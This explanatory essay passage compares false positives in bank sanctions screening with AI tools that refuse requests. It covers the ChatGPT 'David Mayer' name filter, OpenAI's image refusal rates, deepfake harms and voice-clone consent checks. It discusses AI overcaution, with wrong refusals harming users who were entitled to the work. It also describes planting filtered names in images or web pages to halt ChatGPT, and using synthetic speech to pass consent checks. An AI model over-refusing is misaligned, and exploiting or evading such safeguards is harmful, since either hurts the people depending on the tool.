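The usual claim that at least 90 per cent of sanctions alerts are false comes mostly from companies that sell software to reduce them. The best official figure is higher. According to the European Commission's *Instant Payments* (2022), a factsheet on a proposed law, sanctions screening led payment providers to reject up to 9.4 per cent of cross-border instant payments in euros, and 99.8 per cent of those rejections were wrong. At the upper rate, a million payments would produce 94,000 rejections, of which fewer than 200 would be true matches.

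Both figures come from the payments industry, which had an interest in lighter rules, and are at the high end of what it reported. Some providers flagged only 0.4 per cent of such payments. Still, each percentage point meant about 150,000 payments a year that didn't arrive as intended.

Instant payments have this problem because they must go through within ten seconds, and nobody can review an alert in that time. So the bank rejects the payment, much as an AI tool refuses a request on the spot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) acknowledges that most flagged transfers are innocent. It requires each bank to check its own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, instead of screening both parties to every instant transfer. Banks had to make the change by 9 January 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted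 party screening*.

The new rule should cause fewer errors even if the matching software is no better. A bank knows its own customer's birth date and can take an hour over a doubtful match without holding up a payment. Once it has resolved the match, it doesn't have to repeat the check for that customer's later transfers.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms in Britain, reports in *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) that 95 per cent of the firms using automated or repeat screening had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98 per cent had found none among the payments they screened. As far as these firms know, every alert in that time was false. But a firm with no true matches cannot easily tell whether it has no sanctioned customers or its system missed them.

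### Review costs and alert fatigue

A bank employee has to review each alert. If a review takes five minutes, the 10,470 alerts in the example would take about 870 hours, or half a working year, and confirm 475 true matches. At the lowest threshold in the table, the reviews would take more than two working years and confirm only 20 more matches. Allen and Hatfield suggest that the language models in their study could save a great deal of review time, though they didn't measure how much.

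Customers have to wait while firms review false positives. The FCA found that about 44 per cent of firms resolved alerts on customers' names within one working day on average, but more than a quarter took three to five days. About a fifth took that long to resolve alerts on payments. A five-day delay may be very expensive for someone completing a house purchase, and the bank doesn't bear that cost.

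Too many false alerts can also make a bank miss true ones. A reviewer who has dismissed two hundred alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next to be false too, and may stop reading carefully, a problem known as alert fatigue. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021), which covered 30 financial institutions, criticised some of them for trying to catch every possible match regardless of how many alerts this produced. It warned that an institution with too many false positives may overlook true matches and build up a backlog of uninvestigated alerts, but it gave no figures for how often this happened.

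Reviewer fatigue can outweigh the benefit of a lower alert threshold. If reviewers handling 10,470 alerts wrongly dismiss 10 per cent of the true matches, the bank acts on about 428 of the 475 its software finds. With a lower threshold, the software finds 495 true matches, but reviewers must check 50,470 alerts. If the extra load makes them dismiss 20 per cent of the true matches, the bank acts on only 396, about 32 fewer than before.

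The FCA describes a case in which work pressure contributed to a failure at a wholesale bank. Analysts trying to meet internal targets skipped the required step of referring possible sanctions cases to specialists. They missed the connection between a customer's salary payments and ships linked to people under sanctions, and the bank processed the payments. The FCA doesn't say how many false alerts the analysts were handling, so the case shows the effect of hurry more clearly than the effect of fatigue.

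An AI provider that refuses requests automatically avoids these review costs. It also has less reason than a bank to reduce its false positives, because the users it wrongly refuses bear most of the harm. The risk of losing them as customers gives it some incentive, but it is hard to tell a user who leaves after a wrong refusal from one who leaves out of boredom.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. After they agreed a price, the dealer ran a credit check. The report on Ramirez included the alert "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE." A salesman told him that he was on a "terrorist list" and that Nissan would not sell him the car. His wife bought it in her own name.

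The facts come from the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, had offered the OFAC alert as an extra since 2002. Its software compared only a consumer's first and last name with the names on OFAC's list. Thousands of Americans share a name with somebody on that list, and TransUnion could not confirm that any alert it had sold was accurate.

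Ramirez asked TransUnion for his credit file the next day. It sent him the file and a summary of his legal rights, but didn't mention the alert. It then sent a second letter saying that his name was a potential match, but this letter didn't repeat the summary or explain how to dispute the match. Ramirez consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

TransUnion had already lost a very similar case. In 2005 Sandra Jean Cortez, born in May 1944, sued after the company matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in June 1971. The alert had stayed on her file for years despite her efforts to remove it. A jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, but the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. The appeals court called the failure to compare available birth dates "reprehensible". Afterwards, TransUnion required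 first and last names to match exactly and changed the wording from "match" to "potential match", but it still didn't compare birth dates.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who received a letter like his second one during about seven months of 2011. The jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, just over $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

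The US Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four and sent the case back to the lower court. It held that people can sue for damages in federal court only if they have suffered a concrete harm, even when a company has broken a law meant to protect them. TransUnion had sent outside businesses reports with alerts about 1,853 members of the group. The Court compared their harm to defamation and let them sue over the company's careless matching. For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's own files during those months. The majority likened this to leaving a defamatory letter in a desk drawer, and ruled that they could not sue over the matching.

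Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, thought it obviously harmful to receive a letter that identifies you as a possible terrorist. He also pointed out that alerts about nearly a quarter of the group had gone to possible lenders within seven months. Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

The justices disagreed about who could claim damages for matching on names alone, and the Court did not approve of the practice. But the decision makes false positives cheaper for the company that causes them, because more than three-quarters of the people wrongly flagged in that case could not recover anything.

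The reasoning would probably leave a wrongly refused AI user in a weak legal position. An image tool usually shows a refusal only to the person who made the request, so the refusal can't damage their reputation with anyone else. A narrator who lost a paid job because of a false match could at least point to the lost money. But Ramirez could also sue under a statute that requires credit agencies to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, while a narrator would first need to find a law that the provider had broken.

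### "David Mayer"

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It began an answer, then stopped with an error message and ended the conversation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traces the behaviour to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule that checked the model's text before the user saw it. Five other names had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The filter did not apply to the version of OpenAI's models that software developers use.

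A list of this kind protects people from false statements rather than from imitation. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery that he had exposed. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, who said he had not sued and that the company had never contacted him. Zittrain, another law professor, said he had not asked for his name to be blocked. The pattern suggests that OpenAI added names after complaints or bad publicity. But the company did not explain its choices, and the name of a man who had sued it for defamation caused no error.

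OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It then told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name "David Mayer", and by 3 December ChatGPT could write it again. The company would not discuss why the tool had flagged it. ChatGPT still ended the conversation over the other five names when Ars Technica published its list.

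The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) describes David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester whose name a Chechen rebel had once used as an alias. The rebel was dead, but his entry remained on a terrorism watchlist. Mayer's family said that his travel plans were thwarted, his payments frozen and his academic correspondence blocked until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to ChatGPT's failure to say the name, and no evidence connects them. His daughter thought he would almost have enjoyed the episode, because it vindicated his efforts to clear his name.

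Adding aliases to a watchlist, the remedy in the Kovalev example, puts everyone who really has one of those names at risk of the same troubles as the professor.

Neither news report identifies a living David Mayer who was harmed by ChatGPT's error. Ars Technica reasoned that the hundreds or thousands of people who may share the name would find the chatbot harder to use, and that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used it to sort a class list. These examples are plausible but hypothetical. For most people with the name, the error was probably a nuisance for a week or so, if they noticed it at all.

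Hostile users could exploit the filter too, since anyone can stop a product by inserting a name from its hard-coded list. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the data company Scale AI, put the name into a picture of a maths problem in barely legible type. ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture, and a user who hadn't spotted the name would not have known why. A website could have hidden one of the names in its text to keep ChatGPT from reading the page.

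Even a correct match could harm the person named. The filter recognised Jonathan Turley's name as intended, but he complained to The New York Times of being "effectively erased" after pointing out the error. A table of true and false matches would count each blocked answer about him as a success.

### Who pays in AI products

People with ordinary names have the least to do with the risk that a name filter is meant to reduce. A developer's prompt for a picture of "John Smith" triggered Google's celebrity filter, and anyone who shares a politician's name could have the same trouble with a wedding invitation. Rewording the prompt usually takes a minute, but the block is a bigger problem if the name has to appear, as it would for a small business named after its owner.

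Someone who sounds like a listed person can't fix the problem by rephrasing. The same recording gets the same score every time, so false positives repeatedly affect the same people. The 9,995 wrong refusals in the example might come from 9,995 users who are each refused once, or from about 1,000 users who try ten times each and never succeed. The tool's precision is the same in both cases, but in the second it is useless to those 1,000 people. They could include an audiobook narrator or a video maker who wants to correct a line without recording it again.

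Patients may have the most to lose from false positives. Someone with motor neurone disease can clone their voice from recordings and use the clone to speak after they lose their natural speech. If the tool mistakes a healthy user's voice for that of someone on the watchlist, the user can make a better recording or try again next month. A patient's speech may be worse by then, and an old family video may be the only good sample left. A better encoder could reduce these errors, but the provider also needs an exception for cases such as a politician with the same disease, whom a correct match would block.

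Journalists need the names and voices of public figures for much of their work, for example to show viewers how a fake was made. A filter that blocks requests regardless of purpose stops journalists and satirists as well as forgers. A large broadcaster can ask the provider for an exemption or pay an editor to work around the filter. A freelancer filing that evening will probably leave the example out.

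These losses are easy to overlook because nobody sees the picture or clip that a user couldn't make. Newspapers report a fake of a president and name the company whose tool produced it, while a narrator whom the tool wrongly turns away might write a forum post. A provider that responds to publicity will tend to set its threshold for blocking too low, even if it cares about both kinds of error.

#### OpenAI's refusal figures

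OpenAI has published one of the few measurements of this trade-off. The March 2025 addendum to the GPT-4o system card, which covers image generation, reports tests on prompts from red teamers, people who try to make a product misbehave. OpenAI scored the system on avoiding unsafe images and on avoiding wrong refusals, with 1 as a perfect score on each. It compared the safety filters around the image generator alone with the same filters plus refusals by the chat model, which can decline a request before the generator makes an image.

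| | Filters alone | Filters plus chat-model refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe pictures | 0.955 | 0.971 |
| Avoiding wrong refusals | 0.941 | 0.856 |

The extra layer cut the failure rate on safety by about a third, from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent, but raised the rate of wrong refusals nearly two and a half times, from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. Whether that is worthwhile again depends on the base rate. If most requests are harmless, as they surely are in ordinary use, the additional wrong refusals will far outnumber the unsafe pictures prevented.

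Ordinary users should get fewer wrong refusals than 14 in 100, because red teamers write prompts close to the limit of what the rules allow. The scores also cover many kinds of unsafe pictures, so they don't measure how often the system wrongly refused a picture because it mistook someone for a public figure. OpenAI has since replaced that image generator, and the figures are weak evidence about its current one. They are still useful because companies rarely publish both error rates. A provider that publishes only the first row can make almost any additional filter look like an improvement.

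### How people can correct a wrong match

The simplest remedy for false matches is to check a second identifier. A birth date would have distinguished Cortez from the woman on OFAC's list, who was 27 years younger. TransUnion already had this information but didn't use it. At other firms, the FCA found customer records with missing or incomplete birth dates, and some in which staff had typed a placeholder.

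A bank can also keep a list of cleared customers. Once a reviewer confirms that a customer is not the listed person of the same name, the system records the decision and stops raising that alert. This would have helped Professor Mayer more than a better matching formula, since his name was identical to the alias. The bank has to tie the clearance to one customer and one watchlist entry, and review it when either changes. If it suppresses the name altogether, the actual rebel could open an account under it. The Central Bank of the UAE expects institutions to supervise such suppression lists themselves and not leave them to a software vendor.

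A clearance at one bank doesn't bind another bank, an airline or a postal service. Someone whose name resembles one on a watchlist may have to prove to each of them that he or she is a different person, and one wrong entry can cause trouble for decades.

People can appeal only if they know that a system has flagged them. Ramirez found out because a salesman told him, and his credit file omitted the alert. ChatGPT's users saw an error message that gave no reason, and Turley and Zittrain received no notice from OpenAI. A useful notice would state that the tool has found a possible match with a protected person and explain how to challenge it, but would not need to name the person. A forger could use this notice to test altered recordings until one gets through, but can already learn most of the same information from a refusal.

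AI providers could adapt the remedies banks use. A voice tool could ask a wrongly refused user to read a random sentence aloud and show an identity document, which together are good evidence that the voice belongs to the user and that the user isn't the listed person. It could then clear that voice for that account, so the user only has to do this once. But innocent people would have to show an identity document because they sound like someone on the list, and some will reasonably refuse. A patient who can no longer read a sentence aloud would need another route, perhaps a letter from a speech therapist.

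The companies currently offer less. Google comes closest to offering an appeal, since it invites feedback and exempts approved projects, but the exemptions suit businesses better than individuals. ElevenLabs' form for reporting misuse is for people whose voice somebody else has copied, so a user who is wrongly blocked would presumably have to write to customer support. OpenAI corrected the "David Mayer" error within about a week, after the story had spread worldwide, and said it did not comment on individual cases. A sound-alike whose case gets no such publicity can't count on an equally fast correction.

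## People who are on no list

However well a system matches names, voices and faces, a watchlist stops only the requests that target someone on it. If the list is a provider's only identity check, then

share of harmful requests stopped = c × r

where c is the share of harmful requests that target a listed person and r is recall. Suppose 1,000 users set out to make a harmful fake and 100 of them choose a listed person. A system with a recall of 80 per cent stops 80 of the 1,000. A perfect one stops 100, and the other 900 users get what they wanted. Better encoders and more aliases raise r, but they do nothing for c.

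No provider appears to publish an estimate of c. A low value would matter because AI tools can copy private individuals from an uploaded photograph or recording, although their ability to do so from a typed name is limited.

### Copying someone from a name

An image model can usually draw a person from a name alone only if it learned that person's face in training. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested how famous someone has to be for this to work. They took 1,269 people with English Wikipedia pages, from film stars to people hardly anyone looks up, and made up a second name for each by slightly changing every part of the real one, so Jodie Foster became "Jolie Fuster". They then asked four image models for four pictures of each name and used a face encoder to compare the pictures with a real photograph.

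The models often reproduced famous faces. For unfamiliar names, they generated a plausible face that fitted the gender, race and age the name suggested. People with more page views generally got a closer likeness, but fame was only a rough guide, with a correlation between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model (1 would be perfect).

Alper and colleagues also found a way to detect an invented face without having a photograph of the person. A model that has learned a face draws it much the same way every time, while a model that is guessing tends to draw a different stranger each time. If e₁ to e₄ are the embeddings of the four pictures, each scaled to a length of 1, and m is their average, the spread is

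δ = (|e₁ − m|² + |e₂ − m|² + |e₃ − m|² + |e₄ − m|²) ÷ 4

Four identical faces score 0, and four faces whose embeddings are all at right angles to each other score 0.75. On the base version of Stable Diffusion XL, the made-up names averaged 0.58. Anyone could use this test, without uploading a photograph, to see whether a model has learned their face, although a result for a single name is not conclusive.

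The test for whether a name was real combined the spread with a measure of how closely the name's average face resembled the faces for other names. On the same model, it was right 90 per cent of the time for the more famous half of the sample and 70 per cent for the less famous half. For the least famous tenth, it did little better than chance on all four models. Those people have Wikipedia pages, yet the models' output for their names was much like the output for made-up names. A private individual with no page should be even harder to draw by name.

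The four models were versions of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1, and the leading commercial models may have learned many more faces. A larger model doesn't necessarily reproduce faces better, though. The FLUX models are more than three times as large as Stable Diffusion XL but reproduced faces less faithfully, and for the actor Casey Wilson they drew generic faces that didn't match. A product that can search the web while making a picture, such as ChatGPT Images 2.0, might find a face that its model never learned. Obscurity would then protect people who have no photographs online, but not a dentist whose portrait is on the practice's website.

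An invented face can also harm a real person when it appears with that person's name. Parents who have never met a new teacher can't tell that a "police photograph" labeled with the teacher's name shows somebody who doesn't exist.

### Copying someone from a photograph or recording

When a user uploads a file, the tool takes the likeness from the file, so the model doesn't need to have already learned that person's likeness. Voice cloning works this way. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri et al., 2026) mentions a system from 2018 that could already imitate a new voice from a few seconds of speech. Most people have that much speech recorded somewhere, such as in a voicemail greeting or a friend's video.

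A scammer who can't find a recording of a target's voice can make one by phoning them. Sharma and colleagues describe such calls, made to collect a voice sample for a later fraud, and conclude that people with little public information about them are not necessarily at low risk.

The people best able to copy a private individual's face or voice are often those who know them. A stranger might find two photographs of a woman online, while her former partner may have hundreds, and years of voice messages.

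### The voices of relatives and colleagues

Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter and demanded $20,000. Then she heard a voice she mistook for her daughter's, pleading for help. "It sounded just like her," she said, according to WSLS's *Consumer Reports* (2026), a television report on voice cloning.

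Cases like this are hard to attribute to AI with certainty, because the call leaves little evidence of how the scammers made the voice. A terrified parent may mistake an actor's sobbing for their child's. In Tang and Groh's experiment, even listeners under no stress mistook two different speakers for the same person in about a quarter of responses.

The FBI published its first breakdown of losses to AI-related scams in April 2026, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). For 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion that victims reported losing to all internet crime (FBI, 2026). The table compares the main types of scam that can involve a copied voice or face.

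| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | $122 million | $3 million | 2.4% |

The label "AI related" means only that the complaint refers to AI. It covers a victim who guessed that a voice was synthetic. As worded, it would also cover someone who lost their savings to a bogus AI trading program that imitated no one. It leaves out every victim who was fooled by a clone and never suspected it. The breakdown by type is incomplete, since its figures add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million.

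Emergency calls from supposed relatives fall under confidence fraud. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025, but the FBI doesn't make clear whether all of them involved AI. Even if all did, they would account for less than 1 per cent of total AI-related losses.

Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment, produced only 135 complaints that mentioned AI, but the average loss was about $224,000. The FBI includes both AI-written emails and cloned voices in this category, so the figure doesn't show how much was lost to cloned voices alone.

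The FBI argues that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. Its evidence is that total losses are much larger than the losses in complaints that mention AI. The FBI may well be right, but the gap doesn't prove it, because most of those frauds may not have used AI.

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, collects complaints separately and received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. The FTC (2026) doesn't say in its summary how many involved AI. More than half of the money went to people posing as businesses or government agencies, judging by the totals in Quartz (2026). About four in five people who reported an imposter had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700. *Top Scams of 2025* (2026), which covers complaints to the American website Fraud.org, lists impersonation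 of relatives and friends among the ten most common types of scam.

Criminals do impersonate relatives, and some probably use clones, but the recorded losses are small beside those from investment fraud. AARP, an American organisation for older people, points out that fraud is often underreported, so the true losses are probably higher. The totals also exclude the distress of a parent who hangs up without paying.

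Sharma and colleagues describe a workplace fake that was not about money, a recording that appeared to capture a Maryland school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. Police arrested the school's athletic director, who had allegedly made it with a voice-cloning tool. Sharma and colleagues judge that the recording put the principal in physical danger and harmed his reputation. A principal is prominent only in his own school, so a list of national figures would never include him.

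### Sexual images of classmates, colleagues and former partners

Someone who wants a fake sexual picture of a classmate needs one ordinary photograph and a tool that will alter it. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, published a survey in 2025 of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. About one in eight knew someone who had been the target of a fake nude, and about one in 17 said they had been targeted themselves. UNICEF estimated in February 2026 that people had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual fakes during the previous year.

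Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues reported in 2024 that 2.2 per cent of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries said someone had made or shared such an image of them, or threatened to. Tools have improved since, so that rate may be out of date.

These surveys sample the general population, so nearly everyone in them is a private individual. They could undercount victims, because a picture can circulate in a group chat without its subject finding out. Complaints to the authorities give a much less complete count. In 2025 the FBI received 355 AI-related complaints of any kind from people aged 17 or younger, though many young victims may have told a school or the local police instead.

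At the turn of 2026, users of the social network X made such pictures in public by replying to women's photographs and asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center did not examine the requests, so its estimate doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones, or show how many of the real people had consented.

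AI Forensics, a European research group, looked at another 20,000 of Grok's pictures from late December. It found that 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing, about four-fifths of whom appeared to be women. The two groups used different definitions, but both found that more than half of the pictures were sexualised.

A watchlist could have covered the singers, actors and politicians in some of the pictures, but not a woman who had only posted a holiday photograph. In mid-January X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. That rule depends on what the picture shows, so it can protect people the system doesn't recognise.

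Voices can be misused in the same way. One voice actor told Sharma and colleagues that people who modify video games had used an AI copy of the actor's voice in pornographic scenes, and added, "Honestly I do not know how to redress it."

### The Jennifer Crecente chatbot

A chatbot needs very little information about a person to imitate them. Jennifer Ann Crecente was 18 when her former boyfriend murdered her in Texas in 2006. In October 2024 her father, Drew Crecente, received an automatic alert that her name had appeared online. A user of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, had made a chatbot with her name and yearbook photograph. The profile falsely described her as a video game journalist. After the family complained, Character.AI removed the chatbot and said it had broken the company's rule against impersonation.

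No provider would have put a teenager who had died 18 years earlier on a watchlist, so a name check would have found nothing. The chatbot probably didn't resemble her much, since even the occupation in its profile was wrong, but it still distressed her father. A system that scored how closely a chatbot imitated its subject might have rated this one as harmless.

The Crecentes also had advantages that most families lack. Her father had set up the alert and ran a charity in her memory, and her uncle, a well-known games journalist, complained about the chatbot in public. Another family might have found the chatbot months later or not at all.

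### What prominent people can do about a fake

Sharma and colleagues organised harms like these into a taxonomy of the risks of synthetic voices. They used 569 incidents from public databases and government sources, 2,221 Reddit posts and comments, and 1,067 reports from 187 people. The taxonomy sorts 82 risks into six categories, such as cybersecurity, labour rights and psychological harm. Members of the general public were the victims in 235 of the 569 incidents, more than any other group. Another 150 involved high-profile people such as politicians, 112 celebrities and 61 voice actors, with some overlap between the last two.

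The paper acknowledges that its taxonomy doesn't measure how common or how serious each harm is. Just over half of the 187 people were voice actors, and participants could report incidents they only suspected. The taxonomy is more useful for showing how the same technology affects people in different positions.

Prominent people are more likely to know that an attack is coming. A candidate expects fakes before an election and may have staff who look for them. One public servant told Sharma and colleagues that staff at the office occasionally had to deal with cloned voices. A private individual usually has no reason to look, and may hear about a fake only when a friend asks about it or the bank calls.

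A fake of a pupil may reach only two hundred people, compared with the millions a fake of a president can reach, but those two hundred may include nearly everyone the pupil knows. The president's fake will also attract journalists who check it. A fake kidnapping call has to convince only one listener for a few minutes, so a correction the next day is useless.

The president can also rebut the fake more easily. Broadcasters will carry a denial, and records of where the president was that day may disprove the recording. A school principal whose voice is faked in a supposedly private conversation has no comparable record. Private individuals have one advantage, which is that friends and relatives can often reach them directly. Del Mastro could have checked the story by phoning her daughter, if the caller had let her hang up and her daughter had answered.

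Celebrities have lawyers who can demand that a platform remove a fake, and they have media contacts. Bryan Cranston's complaint about Sora 2 led to a joint statement by OpenAI, a union and two large talent agencies. Members of the public mostly have to use each platform's reporting form. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but don't directly test, that attackers have an incentive to choose people whose voices are useful and who can't put up much resistance. That would make people without lawyers more likely targets.

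Removing an AI imitation doesn't always end the harm, even for someone with a public career. The voice actor Erica Lindbeck asked for a video to be taken down because it used an AI imitation of her voice to sing. The video came down, but people then harassed her online and she deleted her Twitter account.

### Reasons to list public figures anyway

The same evidence gives providers a good reason to start with public figures. Sharma and colleagues argue that public figures face a heightened risk because attackers can find many hours of their speech, along with their faces and biographical details. An attacker can use the recordings to make a better clone and the personal details to make the accompanying story more convincing.

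Prominent people also appear in the incident counts far more often, relative to their numbers, than the general public does. Politicians, other high-profile people and celebrities account for 262 of the 569 incidents, slightly more than the general public. If one person in a thousand belonged to these groups, their rate per person would be more than a thousand times everyone else's. The real difference is surely smaller, because incident databases rely heavily on news reports and journalists are more likely to write about a fake of a senator than a fake of a private citizen. But this bias would have to be enormous to account for the whole difference.

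A list of public figures can also protect people who aren't on it. In many scams, criminals copy one person's likeness to take money from someone else. The FBI describes fraudulent investment clubs that recruit victims with AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. A tool that refuses to copy those public figures protects the people who would have believed the fakes. Investment fraud accounts for about 70 per cent of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, though the FBI doesn't say how much of that involved a famous face or voice. The 235 incidents with victims from the general public probably include some of these scams, so they can't all count as cases that a watchlist would have missed.

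Providers have good reason to list public figures but not to rely on the list alone, because blocking clones of a president does not stop anyone from cloning a private citizen's daughter.

### Why a list of everyone would fail

A watchlist of names cannot be extended to cover everyone, because the filter would then refuse every prompt that named a person, including harmless requests such as one for a birthday card.

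Listing everyone's voice or face would overwhelm the system with false matches. The formula for voice matching shows that these become more likely as the list grows. If the list held the roughly 340 million people in the United States, keeping false alarms at 5 per cent would require a rate of about one false match in 6.6 billion comparisons. In Kato's study, the encoder trained on Japanese voice actors wrongly matched clones of unlisted actors about once in 5,000 comparisons.

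Putting everyone on the list would not solve the problem, even with a perfect encoder. Every recording of a real person would match somebody, often the user, and the provider would still have to find out whether the speaker had agreed to the clone. It could do that with a consent check, without recognising the voice.

Every provider would also need a sample of each person's face and voice, or access to a shared database of them. Sharma and colleagues count collecting and reusing voice data without informed consent as a risk in itself. Illinois has regulated companies' use of voiceprints and other biometric data since 2008, and European data protection law gives extra protection to biometric data that identifies a person. Providers that needed permission would not get it from everyone, so some people would still be on no list.

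Those who agreed would take on a new risk, because anyone who stole the reference recordings could use them to clone the speakers' voices, and nobody can replace a voice as they would a stolen bank card. A provider could reduce this risk by deleting the recordings and keeping only the embeddings. But embeddings from one encoder generally don't work with another, so the provider would have to ask everyone for a new sample whenever it changed encoders.

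Somebody would have to check that each sample came from the right person. Otherwise an abusive man could enrol his former partner's face under his own name and approve pictures of her. A provider can compare a president's sample with thousands of broadcasts, but for a private individual it would probably need a live recording and an identity document, which some people don't have. Children would need an adult to enrol them, but sometimes they need protection from a relative.

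The list would also never be finished. More than 100 million babies are born each year, children's faces and voices change as they grow, and illness can alter an adult's voice within weeks. A provider that didn't keep collecting new samples would gradually stop recognising people who believed they were protected.

A voluntary list, like OpenAI's opt-out for pictures, would be easier to run. It could help someone who has left a violent partner and expects an attack, but they would have to enrol with every provider whose tools the partner might use. But Del Mastro's daughter would have had no reason to enrol before the call.

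## Protections that do not depend on a list

A voice tool can protect Deborah Del Mastro's daughter without having her name on a list. It can require every user to provide evidence that the speaker has agreed to be copied, or block certain kinds of content about any real person. If somebody makes a fake anyway, the law may require a website to take it down.

### Three ways to ask for consent

The simplest consent check is a box that users tick to state that they have the right to copy the voice. Ticking it takes honest users only a second. The box deters some people who would clone a friend's voice as a joke but don't want to lie about it, though it won't stop fraudsters, who will tick it anyway. It also gives the company clear grounds to close an account later.

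A spoken consent check requires the user to submit a recording of the speaker reading a set text that agrees to the clone. A clip from a podcast or voicemail greeting is unlikely to contain that text, so it usually won't pass. But the recording doesn't prove that a person spoke the words. In 2024, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate used synthetic speech to get past this kind of check.

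A live reading is harder to fake. The tool shows a new sentence each time, gives the speaker a few minutes to read it aloud, and compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. An old recording won't contain the sentence, and a user who reads it in their own voice can't then clone somebody else's.

In March 2025 the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports published a comparison of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. Justin Brookman, the organisation's director of technology policy, described the results to a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025). Four of the products relied on the user's own statement, and the researchers easily cloned the voice with each.

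| Product | Evidence of consent | Name or email enough to open an account |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar statement | No |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar statement | Yes |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar statement | Yes |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar statement | Yes |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Speech recorded during the check | No |

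ElevenLabs had the only working watchlist in the 2024 test of politicians' voices, but it cloned the Consumer Reports employee's voice without any technical check on consent. The employee was not on the watchlist, so the block on famous voices did not apply.

Accounts of Resemble's check differ slightly. Brookman told the senators that both Descript and Resemble required a specific phrase, while IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) says Resemble required audio recorded in real time for a user's first clone. According to IT Brew, the researchers got around both checks, but the resulting Resemble clone was not convincing. They tested only one person's voice, so the results show which checks existed but not how often they fail. The companies may have changed their products since.

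Brookman recommended that companies ask for a recording of a unique script, and that they collect credit card details so that investigators can trace a fraudulent clip to a user. A card number doesn't prevent the clone, and asking for one shuts out some teenagers and people without bank accounts. Consumer Reports also wanted companies to block clones of celebrities and politicians, so it regards a watchlist as an addition to a consent check. The two work well together because a watchlist can still block a clone of a president's voice when a user gets around the consent check.

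### A live check in practice

The Turkish voice service described in *Alania-2* uses the strictest kind of check for one product and the weakest for another. Before the company makes a "professional" clone, which needs one to five minutes of speech, the speaker must read a random Turkish sentence aloud in a web browser. The sentence is one of about three million combinations and expires after 15 minutes. A speech recogniser checks the words, and an encoder checks that the voice matches the uploaded recordings.

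The developers tested the voice comparison on 13 consenting participants. At a threshold of 0.45, it rejected 0.5 per cent of genuine readings and accepted 0.45 per cent of readings by somebody else. In one live trial, a different speaker scored 0.20, and the system rejected that person within three seconds.

A consent check avoids the false matches that multiply as a watchlist grows. It compares the reading only with the recordings the same user has just supplied, so it makes one comparison however many people the service protects. If a company used the Turkish encoder at the same threshold to search a list of 500 people, about 90 per cent of unlisted voices would match someone on it, assuming the comparisons were independent. The same encoder could still support a consent check that protects everyone.

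The reported error rates are less certain than they look. The developers had only 84 pairs of recordings by the same speaker. A single rejection among 84 would be 1.2 per cent, so the reported rejection rate of 0.5 per cent must be an estimate rather than a count. Even if the system had accepted all 84, the true rejection rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5 per cent. The impostor test used 2,460 pairs, but these were recordings of different people, not synthetic copies of the right person. To guard against such copies, the developers' service refuses to generate any sentence that a speaker is currently supposed to read, but a cloning tool from another company has no such rule.

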